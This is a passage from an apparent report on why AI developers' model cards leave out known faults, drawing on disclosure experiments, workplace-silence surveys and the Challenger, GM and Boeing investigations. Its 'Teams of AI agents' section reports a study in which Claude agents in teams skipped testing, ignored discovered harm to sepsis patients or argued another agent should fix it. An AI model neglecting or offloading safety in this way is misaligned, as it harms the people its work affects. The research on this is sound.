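*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last step, from the company to its customers, using a laboratory game in which a sender could choose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent. The full-disclosure theory predicts instead that receivers will assume the worst about silence, so senders will gain nothing by withholding information.

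Suppose the sender holds a number from 1 to 5 and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If receivers guess 2.5 when the sender is silent, instead of the 1 that the theory predicts, senders with a 1 or a 2 earn more by staying silent. These senders' numbers average 1.5, so the receivers guess too high by 1 on average.

Senders in the experiment seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Similarly, a product manager who leaves a fault off a model card may have correctly judged that customers won't infer anything from the omission.

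Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback, so practice with feedback might correct it. AI customers get only some of the feedback they would need. When a judge complains about invented citations, a law firm learns that the model makes them up, but not whether the developer already knew. The firm learns to distrust the model's citations, but not blank entries in model cards. Real customers also have more reason to trust a blank entry than the receivers in the game did, because the developer may not have run the test.

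### Random answers that protect the person who says yes

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's random reviews keep a manager from working out who complained. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a survey of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

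For about half the workers, the system recorded the answers as given. For the rest, it kept every "yes" but changed a random 20% of "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this before asking the questions. If a recorded "yes" leaked, the worker could say that the computer had put it there. Boudreau and colleagues call this method hard garbling. The table gives their estimates of the share of workers who reported each kind of harassment, corrected for the random changes.

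| Harassment by the supervisor | Answers recorded as given | Some "no" answers changed to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The left-hand column includes workers whose interviewers tried other ways of winning their trust. Compared with the plainest version of the survey, the random answers raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. The increase was smaller for threats, which workers were already more willing to report.

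Two gentler methods had no clear effect. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask which team or supervisor the worker had. A company that relies on a friendly manner and a promise of confidentiality may therefore not hear about unwelcome findings.

Confusion doesn't appear to explain the increase. Boudreau and colleagues asked two comprehension questions, and 8.8% of the workers got at least one wrong. Counting all those workers as having answered "no" still left increases between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The interviewers also asked everyone a sensitive question about leave requests without any random answers, and the two groups answered it alike. So the protection itself seems to have caused the increase, more than any general feeling of trust.

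The company can't tell which answers are real, but it can recover the total. If t is the share of workers who mean "yes", the system records those answers plus 20% of the others:

recorded share = t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

Rearranging gives

t = (recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8

If 57 of 1,000 workers want to report physical harassment, the system records their 57 answers as yes and changes about 189 of the other 943 answers to yes, for a total of 246. The formula gives (0.246 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.0575, or about 57 workers. If a supervisor obtained the list and punished everyone on it, about 77% of them would be people who had not reported harassment.

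The computer has to make the changes. In a 1965 method, respondents secretly roll a die and answer "yes" if it shows a 1 or a 2, regardless of the truth. But frightened people may ignore the die and answer "no". If enough of them do that, a "yes" again suggests that the respondent meant it.

The results also show that the company's ordinary channels missed most physical harassment. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment in the direct survey whether they had already used an internal channel. Based on their replies, the company would have known about physical harassment of just under 1% of workers, about a sixth of the 5.7% estimated with random answers. Waiting for a second complaint would have missed even more cases, because only 8% of the teams in which somebody reported sexual harassment had another person who did.

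### Could it work for twelve engineers?

Suppose an AI company asks a team of twelve, "Do you know of a serious fault that is missing from the draft model card?", and each "no" has a 20% chance of being recorded as a "yes". A team with nothing to report will produce an average of 2.4 recorded "yes" answers. If two engineers know of a fault, the expected count is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, but a team with nothing to report will also produce four or more about 21% of the time. If the system records no "yes" answers, the same formula gives minus three as the estimated number of engineers who know of a fault.

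A small team would do better to fix the number of changed answers in advance, as Boudreau and colleagues did by setting two out of every ten responses to "yes". The computer would secretly pick two of the twelve engineers and record "yes" for them whatever they answer. If nobody reports a fault, the count is always exactly two, so a count of three proves that at least one engineer really answered "yes". If one engineer reports a fault, the count reaches three unless the computer picked that engineer, so the company finds out 10 times in 12, or 83% of the time. If two engineers report, it finds out more than 98% of the time.

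The greater precision reduces the protection, because a manager who sees three names knows that one of those people spoke up, and may remember that only one of them works on audio. The survey also shows only that somebody is worried, not what the fault is, so the company has nothing specific to put on a model card. Whether a fault is "serious" is also less clear than whether a supervisor hit someone, so one anxious engineer could set off an alarm every month.

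It could still be used to trigger interviews. An outside firm could hold the answers and tell the company only whether the count was above two. If it was, a reviewer from another department could interview all twelve engineers in private, which wouldn't single anyone out.

The original version works better for a whole company. If 48 of 480 engineers know of a missing fault, the estimate would usually fall within about 20 of the true number. With that precision, the company could distinguish a few unhappy testers from a widespread problem without looking at any team's answers separately.

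### Teams of AI agents

A fault can also go unreported when nobody is afraid to report it, because everyone assumes that reporting it is somebody else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using AI agents, all Claude models, and no human participants.

In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

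In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some argued that the harm didn't need fixing or that another agent should deal with it, and others ignored it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This figure is less certain than the gap itself, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned agents to teams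 but only observed their behaviour afterwards. Another Claude model read the transcripts and classified the behaviour.

Several obvious remedies, such as having agents review one another's work or telling them to treat the safety of the whole system as their personal responsibility, did not reliably close the gap. In one version, any coder with a safety concern had to escalate it to the project manager. Many human organisations have this rule, but a coder who never runs the finished program has no concern to escalate.

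Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making the whole program meet the safety goal and was allowed to change any file to do so. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24-point gain from using a single agent. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points.

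The second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, gave less support to the idea. Teams did worse than single agents by 3 to 17 points, depending on the model, but a safety lead alone recovered only 1.5 points on average. The lead and the written specification together recovered 8.5 points of the average 12.4-point gap. Testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16% of this gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

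In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Here the lead was outside the usual chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. Claude Opus 4.1 was the model that showed a clear gap, with teams under such a lead receiving higher ethics scores than a single agent.

These results apply fairly directly to developers that use teams of agents to build or test software, at least if the agents are Claude models. They are weaker evidence about human engineers, who have careers to protect and can talk to each other informally. But the agents had no launch bonus to lose and no angry manager to fear, and problems still went unfixed. An AI company could therefore remove every penalty for reporting problems and still miss faults that neither of two teams considers its responsibility. One easy measure to try would be giving one person the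 job of testing the finished model, with the authority to change its model card.

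## Surveys and interviews with engineers and AI staff

Most participants in the laboratory experiments risked little more than an awkward moment, whereas employees also have to think about their salaries, promotions and working relationships. Researchers have mostly used surveys and interviews to study how these concerns affect what employees report.

### Silence in ordinary workplaces

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems, so silence is as much a product of the organisation as of the individual. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the article, traces this to managers who dislike criticism from below and believe they know best. Such managers ask for little feedback and react badly to what they get, and staff come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous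 or pointless.

Staff may be wrong to think that people are punished for speaking up. If someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may connect the two and pass the story on. Staff can therefore keep quiet even if the company has never punished anyone for raising a concern, and managers may take their silence for agreement.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is based on interviews with 40 full-time employees, all part-time business students, about problems they had kept from their superiors. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. The participants had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so people with such experiences may be overrepresented.

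Respondents most often avoided discussing the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Some felt able to raise only certain issues, usually about specific tasks or projects. By analogy, a tester might readily report a phantom jingle but hesitate to say that the test schedule is too short to catch such faults. The tester might also find the jingle harder to mention if it reflected badly on the colleague who chose the training data.

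| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Inexperience or a junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming somebody else | 20% |
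| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Most people gave several reasons for staying silent. Fewer than a quarter mentioned retaliation, so a rule against it would leave much of the silence in place. More of them worried about being labeled. Milliken and colleagues suggest that someone seen as a "troublemaker" loses colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well, even if no manager does anything a policy could forbid. An anonymous channel might prevent the label, but it would do little for people who expect no response. Those people need to see that earlier reports had an effect.

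Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also reluctant to raise it. If everyone who has seen a fault has the same reason to keep quiet, a company that relies on several people having seen it may be little more likely to hear about it than if only one person had.

NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which people who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns. This effect was significantly smaller among people who thought their supervisor was open to input.

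### Status reports that lean one way

Bad news can get lost when people stay silent, or when they make their weekly reports slightly too optimistic. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, studied distortion of both kinds. A project manager might exaggerate problems, for example, to get more staff or to make an ordinary result look as if they had rescued the project.

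The two biases don't cancel out. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 projects are in trouble. The managers of 15 of these report that all is well, and the managers of 15 healthy projects report trouble. Executives receive the right number of warnings, but half are false, and half of the troubled projects go unreported. An executive who investigates a few false alarms may also start to discount the real ones.

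Anandasivam and Premm report a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on information systems for government agencies. Respondents were more likely to bias their status reports on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. A flagship AI model is a large and important project for its developer. If the same pattern holds in AI development, the releases with the most users will have the least reliable internal reports, unless the developer has strong controls.

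### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team studying medication errors in hospitals. Trained medical investigators measured the errors, and Edmondson assessed how well each nursing unit worked together. The researchers expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer mistakes.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that, across eight hospital units, the detected error rate was higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. Edmondson argued that the rate depended both on how many errors people made and on how willing they were to report them. Willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

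The units differed in how they treated mistakes. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old" after an error. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson calls this atmosphere psychological safety. It varied between wards of the same hospital, in groups of typically four to 20 people. An AI company with a reputation for openness could therefore still have a team in which nobody reports anything.

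A simple formula shows why a low count can mislead:

detected errors = errors made × share that come to light

If an open ward has 20 errors and 80% become known, the count is 16. If a punitive ward has 40 errors and 25% become known, the count is 10, so that ward looks safer despite having twice as many errors.

The share of errors that staff report can be tiny. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, a study in a state psychiatric hospital, cites earlier research at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. When so few errors are reported, a ward whose nurses report two in a thousand will seem twice as dangerous as an equally careful ward whose nurses report one.

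Eight units is a small sample, and the better-rated units may have differed in other ways, such as how many drugs their patients needed. Later research has not always found the same pattern. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked positive safety attitudes to fewer errors. Those four counted errors using nurses' own accounts or records, and openness should have raised those counts. The lower counts therefore suggest that a good safety climate can also prevent errors, sometimes enough to outweigh the extra reporting.

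An inspiring manager may not be enough to get staff to report errors. *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety*, another review, describes a survey of 144 American nurses in which an inspirational leadership style had no significant overall effect on willingness to report errors. Its direct effect was negative, but an improvement in the safety climate offset this, especially feedback about errors and a non-punitive response to them.

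The number of faults in an AI developer's bug tracker is ambiguous in the same way. A team with three entries may have a good model or testers who are afraid to report faults, and a manager who rewards low counts will tend to get the second. One way to tell is to have another team test the model independently. If it finds ten faults and eight are already in the tracker, the original testers are probably recording most of the faults they find. If only two are there, the original testers either missed the other eight or didn't report them, and the company has reason to find out which.

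### What engineers do with a concern

Most of the detailed interviews with technology workers date from around 2022, before ChatGPT's release changed the industry. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns with systems they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Most interviewees worked on some kind of "smart" machine, but only one worked for a large technology company at the time.

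The outcome of raising a concern depended heavily on how much it threatened the employer's interests. Bugs were the easiest to raise, because fixing them usually suited the employer. One engineer found a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. The company was nervous after several well-publicised accidents, so it investigated at once and traced the problem to a data-entry error.

Another engineer had to write software that rounded the coordinates of houses to decide whether they qualified for insurance. The rounding could wrongly exclude people, so the engineer proposed a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client refused to discuss it, and the manager threatened to fire the engineer, who resigned. The homeowners needed to know about the problem, but disclosing it to the client would have achieved nothing because the client already knew.

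Managers who agree with a concern may still decline to fix it. An engineer whose employer wanted to track workers' phones suggested turning the tracking off when the workers left the building site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work. Mentioning the problem in the product's documentation would have taken much less work, but a manager who has just declined to fix a problem may not want to disclose it.

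Some engineers won changes by giving management a reason other than their real concern. One researcher, worried that a tool for identifying faces would lead to surveillance, told management that the team was too short-staffed to build it and proposed an easier tool that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. Management agreed, but the stated reason for the change was staffing, so anyone who later wrote about the tool's risks from the project's records might never learn of the surveillance concern.

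Engineers said their savings, dependants and visas affected whether they could risk objecting. Some immigrants who lose their jobs have to find another quickly or leave the country. Several engineers also found it harder to object in a friendly workplace, and one preferred working remotely because the distance made the manager's opinion matter less. Psychological safety therefore seems to require more than pleasant relations, since people may stay quiet to protect those relations.

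Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their results can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some idea, describing Norwegian research based on a broader 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret doesn't establish that they had kept quiet, or that anything was wrong with the software.

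### Responsible-AI staff without a veto

Some companies have teams of specialists who are paid to find and raise problems such as unfair treatment of certain groups. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of such teams. They found that the specialists' colleagues were generally welcoming but that the specialists lacked the authority to require changes before a launch.

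Product managers controlled the time and money, and were under pressure to meet launch dates. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when major changes would delay the release. Specialists had better experiences when they joined while the product was still an idea. But a review done before the model exists can't find all of its faults, so a developer would still need somebody with authority at the end of development.

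Another difficulty was that companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users. Engineers offered fairness tests asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving a harm alone would cost more money than reducing it, and never saw evidence that strong. If a company demands this much proof before it acts, staff can know about a limitation for months without the company accepting that it is real.

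Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the informal relationships the specialists relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Knowledge of a fault can be lost this way, without anyone hiding it, when the person who knew about it moves to another team. A written record with a named owner would preserve that knowledge.

Some specialists, like the engineer with the face-recognition tool, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product". Others left their jobs. One who had started a company's AI ethics work resigned partly because they expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and to have no protection if they had to blow the whistle.

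Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics teams who had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director denied ever noticing such a problem around a launch and said issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in that part of the business. Edmondson's results suggest another reason why few issues might surface.

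Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews may understate the problems if the people with the most to tell were the most restricted, or overstate them if frustrated staff were keener to talk. The paper also cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented, so the complaint isn't confined to the people interviewed.

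### Why documentation stays thin

Developers also omit information for more mundane reasons. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, summarise earlier research as finding that documentation is slow and mentally tiring to write, and that developers often give it low priority when time is short. They built a tool that uses a language model to draft a model card from files developers already have, such as research papers and configuration files.

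They tested it on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. Just over half of the drafts were entirely correct, and most were close in meaning to the cards people had written. The match was weaker in sections that required interpretation, including "Caveats and Recommendations", where remaining concerns belong. Draft quality depended most on whether the model had a research paper.

Automation should therefore help if the developer has written a limitation down but hasn't had time to copy it into the card. It can't add a fault that exists only in a tester's memory. It might even make such omissions harder to notice, because readers have less reason to question a card that looks complete.

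Some concerns are also hard to record on a model card. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that practices such as model cards give quantified evidence more authority than people's lived experience. A card has an obvious place for an error rate, but a less obvious one for a user's account of why a voice assistant felt demeaning, or for a phantom jingle that a tester can't reproduce. Widder proposes that technical methods should make their own limits clear. On a model card, this could mean a section for observations that the developer takes seriously but can't yet measure.

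### Recent evidence from AI companies

Evidence from inside frontier developers is more recent but less systematic. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems in AI, said that many of the current and former staff it had heard from did not know how their companies' internal reporting channels worked, or did not trust them. One found it uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected subtle consequences for using the channels, more than outright dismissal.

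That discomfort is understandable, since asking about the hotline suggests that the person has something to report. A company could avoid this by sending its policy to everyone. Distrust is harder to fix, and people who talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October on a survey by Movchan Agency, a communications agency. The survey found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing their shares in the company.

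It is unclear how many people the agency surveyed or how it found them, so these percentages deserve little weight as estimates for the industry. A communications agency also benefits from results that attract headlines. The question covered worries about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include an engineer who doubted a benchmark score and said nothing.

Even if the figure is right, it isn't obviously worse than what Milliken and colleagues found in ordinary workplaces two decades earlier, when 85% of interviewees had kept quiet at least once. Nor does it mean that AI workers suppress 82% of their concerns. Suppose each respondent had 20 chances to raise a concern and independently stayed silent 8% of the time. The share who had been silent at least once would be

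1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81

If they had only five chances each, they would have to stay silent 29% of the time to produce a similar result. A developer running its own survey could learn more by asking people how many concerns they had in the past three months and how many they raised.

The equity answer is more distinctive, because Milliken's interviewees spoke mainly about labels, relationships and promotions. An engineer whose shares could be worth more than several years' salary has a reason to avoid dismissal, and perhaps also anything that would lower the company's value. The survey can't separate these motives. Protecting the shares of people who report problems would address the concern about dismissal but not the one about the company's value.

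### What self-reports cannot establish

People who hide things at work may also hide them from researchers, as many of the Bangladeshi garment workers seem to have done when the survey did not protect them with random answers. AI staff with non-disclosure agreements may be similarly careful. But an anonymous survey lets a disgruntled employee exaggerate without consequences, so the results could understate or overstate the problem.

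Respondents can report a failure to disclose only if they noticed it. A team lead who persuaded themselves that a fault was trivial will honestly answer that they have never suppressed a serious concern. After a public failure, an engineer may also remember a vague unease as a clear warning. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight and the wish to look good could have affected their interviews.

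An employee also sees only part of the process by which test results reach a model card. A tester can say that they told the team lead about a fault, but may not know whether the lead told anyone else or whether a lawyer later removed a sentence about it. If the card omits the fault, the tester may blame the wrong person. The tester may also have been mistaken about the fault, in which case leaving it out did customers no harm.

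Establishing what happened to a particular finding requires dated records, such as test logs, emails and successive drafts, that show who knew what before the outcome was clear. Companies rarely share these records with academics, but after an accident official investigators can often force companies to hand them over.

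## Official investigations of engineering failures

Investigators of engineering failures use memos, drafts and meeting notes to establish who knew about a fault, what they wrote down, how far the finding was passed on, who decided what to do about it, and what the company told its customers. The best-documented cases come from spaceflight, cars, aircraft and heart implants. None involved an AI model, but in each, someone inside the organisation had good evidence of a fault before the public did.

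### Challenger: a recommendation reversed overnight

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

Thiokol's engineers knew that cold was a danger and put their advice in writing. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch from charts, faxes and testimony. On a call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was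 appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed the engineers' reasoning and warned that such a limit might delay the launch until April.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the other engineers, and Thiokol faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

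Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later testified that NASA usually made Thiokol prove a booster was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to try to prove that it would fail. They couldn't, because every earlier flight with damaged seals had returned safely. The evidence was too weak to settle the matter either way, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. If an AI company releases a model unless somebody can prove harm, a tester who has heard a voice model produce a phantom jingle once in several hundred calls will lose the argument too.

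The engineers' objection went no further than Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz. At about 11:30 that night, they phoned the head of the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss rough seas around the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered those a matter for his own level, and one that Thiokol had now settled. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. The final fax gave Thiokol's position but did not mention that its engineers still opposed it. NASA's later rules on recording dissent address this gap.

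### How damage became acceptable

The dispute dated back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

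Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but on the second flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. By 1984 managers were prepared to accept 0.090 inches of damage because a seal with 0.095 inches cut out of it had held in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a seal in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed the joint. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next flight seem less risky.

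Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the management chain. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its booster O-ring seals at 53°F, and black soot was later found behind them, a sign that hot gas had leaked past. Thiokol then prepared an 18-page briefing warning that cold made such leaks more likely. At the top-level review nine days later, managers presented a single page that did not mention temperature. It gave "redundancy" as one reason to accept the risk, even though NASA had stopped classifying the second O-ring as a reliable backup in December 1982.

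In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint because of the O-ring damage, which required him to address the problem before each flight. He waived it six times in a row. The officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, managers at Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell asked to close the O-ring entry while his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch, so the quality staff did not flag it at the final review. Mulloy called the closure an error. An AI company that presses teams to reduce their number of open bugs could lose track of a known limitation in the same way.

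In August 1985 managers did give NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage to the shuttle's booster joint, but they concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this history alone was enough to require a repair before the next flight. The astronauts were not told about the problem. Their chief, John Young, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

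The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance. People notice something the design does not allow for, analyse it in good faith, and find a reason to accept it. They then judge the next anomaly against that one instead of against the original design. On Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers, and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

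Much of the commission's evidence supports Vaughan. Reviewers tracked only anomalies outside earlier experience, so recurring damage stopped counting as an anomaly. But not everyone accepted the damage. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo that the joint could cause "loss of human life". The evening before the launch, the engineers said plainly that the flight would go beyond anything they had tested. Normalisation explains the managers' lack of alarm better than their failure to pass the objection on. Mulloy argued that there was no violation to report because no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint. Aldrich answered that the programme required managers to report critical problems.

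The two explanations call for different remedies. Punishing rule-breakers would do little about normalisation, but comparing each result with the original standard might help. If an AI developer compares each model only with the one before it, a failure rate that rises from 2% to 3%, 4% and then 5% will look like a series of small changes, even though the fourth model fails two and a half times as often as the first.

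### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted several of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2014, after eleven years of missteps, GM recalled the cars. NHTSA (2014), the US car safety regulator, put the number of recalled cars in the United States at about 2.2 million. By then, investigators had linked at least 13 deaths to the switch (Insurance Journal, 2014).

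General Motors engineers knew by 2004 that the engine could cut out, but they classed this as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. This mattered because a safety defect requires a recall, while fixing an inconvenience competes for money with other improvements. The investigator Anton Valukas found that a product safety team had tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

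*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that included engineers from across the vehicle so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another. GM needed this kind of review to connect the ignition switch with the airbags, but making the connection still took years. Valukas wrote that the switch issue passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), and he could not identify any actual decision-maker. One executive told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody carries it out.

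In 2006 GM began using a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so engineers who later investigated crashes had no reason to suspect that newer cars contained a different part. They never compared the two versions, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, but an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did. Similarly, when a developer changes a model without changing its name, complaints are hard to interpret because nobody can tell which version the customer was using.

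GM's staff also chose their words carefully. GM deleted a warning that the cars could "stall" from the first draft of a service bulletin before sending it to dealers and the regulator in December 2005, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). In 2008 trainers gave engineers a list of substitute terms. The list replaced "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* Staff were probably already avoiding such words before the training, since the bulletin came first.

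Some of this advice is defensible, because a careless joke in an email can mislead a jury. Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reports that the trainers also banned terms such as "widow-maker" and "Hindenburg". But an engineer who searches old reports for "defect" or "stall" will miss those that use the approved wording. An AI company would have the same problem if its testers had to write "suboptimal citation behaviour" when a model invents court cases.

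GM's lawyers saw the lawsuits, and some were warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, suggests that junior lawyers tend to rely on the ordinary chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. At GM, that chain led to more committees. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and concluded that the chief executive had not known the details. GM dismissed 15 employees, and the government fined it $35 million for its delay.

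### Boeing: software left out of the manual

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines is the clearest evidence of a commercial motive. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots of the previous 737, according to congressional investigators quoted by AirInsight. On 100 aircraft, that would have cost Boeing at least $100 million. Few AI companies are likely to have a contract under which disclosing a limitation could lose them such a specific sum, but a large customer's threat to delay an order could have a similar effect.

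Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* reports that in 2013 Boeing employees described MCAS to the FAA as an addition to an existing system, which helped them avoid closer scrutiny and extra training. A separate entry in the pilots' manual would have undercut that description. Boeing also assumed that pilots could deal with a malfunction even if they had never heard of MCAS. That assumption, if correct, would have made it less harmful to leave MCAS out of the manual, so it supported a choice that also served Boeing's commercial interest.

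A second omission concerned a warning meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. The FAA had certified it as standard equipment. Business Jet Traveler reports that it did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and that Boeing knew this but kept delivering aircraft without telling most airlines. Pilots were worse off than if the warning had never been listed as a feature, because they could take its silence to mean that the sensors agreed.

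The regulator should have been a second, independent route for such findings, but the FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing's own employees. Investigators called this "conflicted representation", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. These employees had to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries and pushed to keep to schedule. Managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Findings that did reach the FAA could still be rejected. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

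### Guidant: a flaw fixed only in new units

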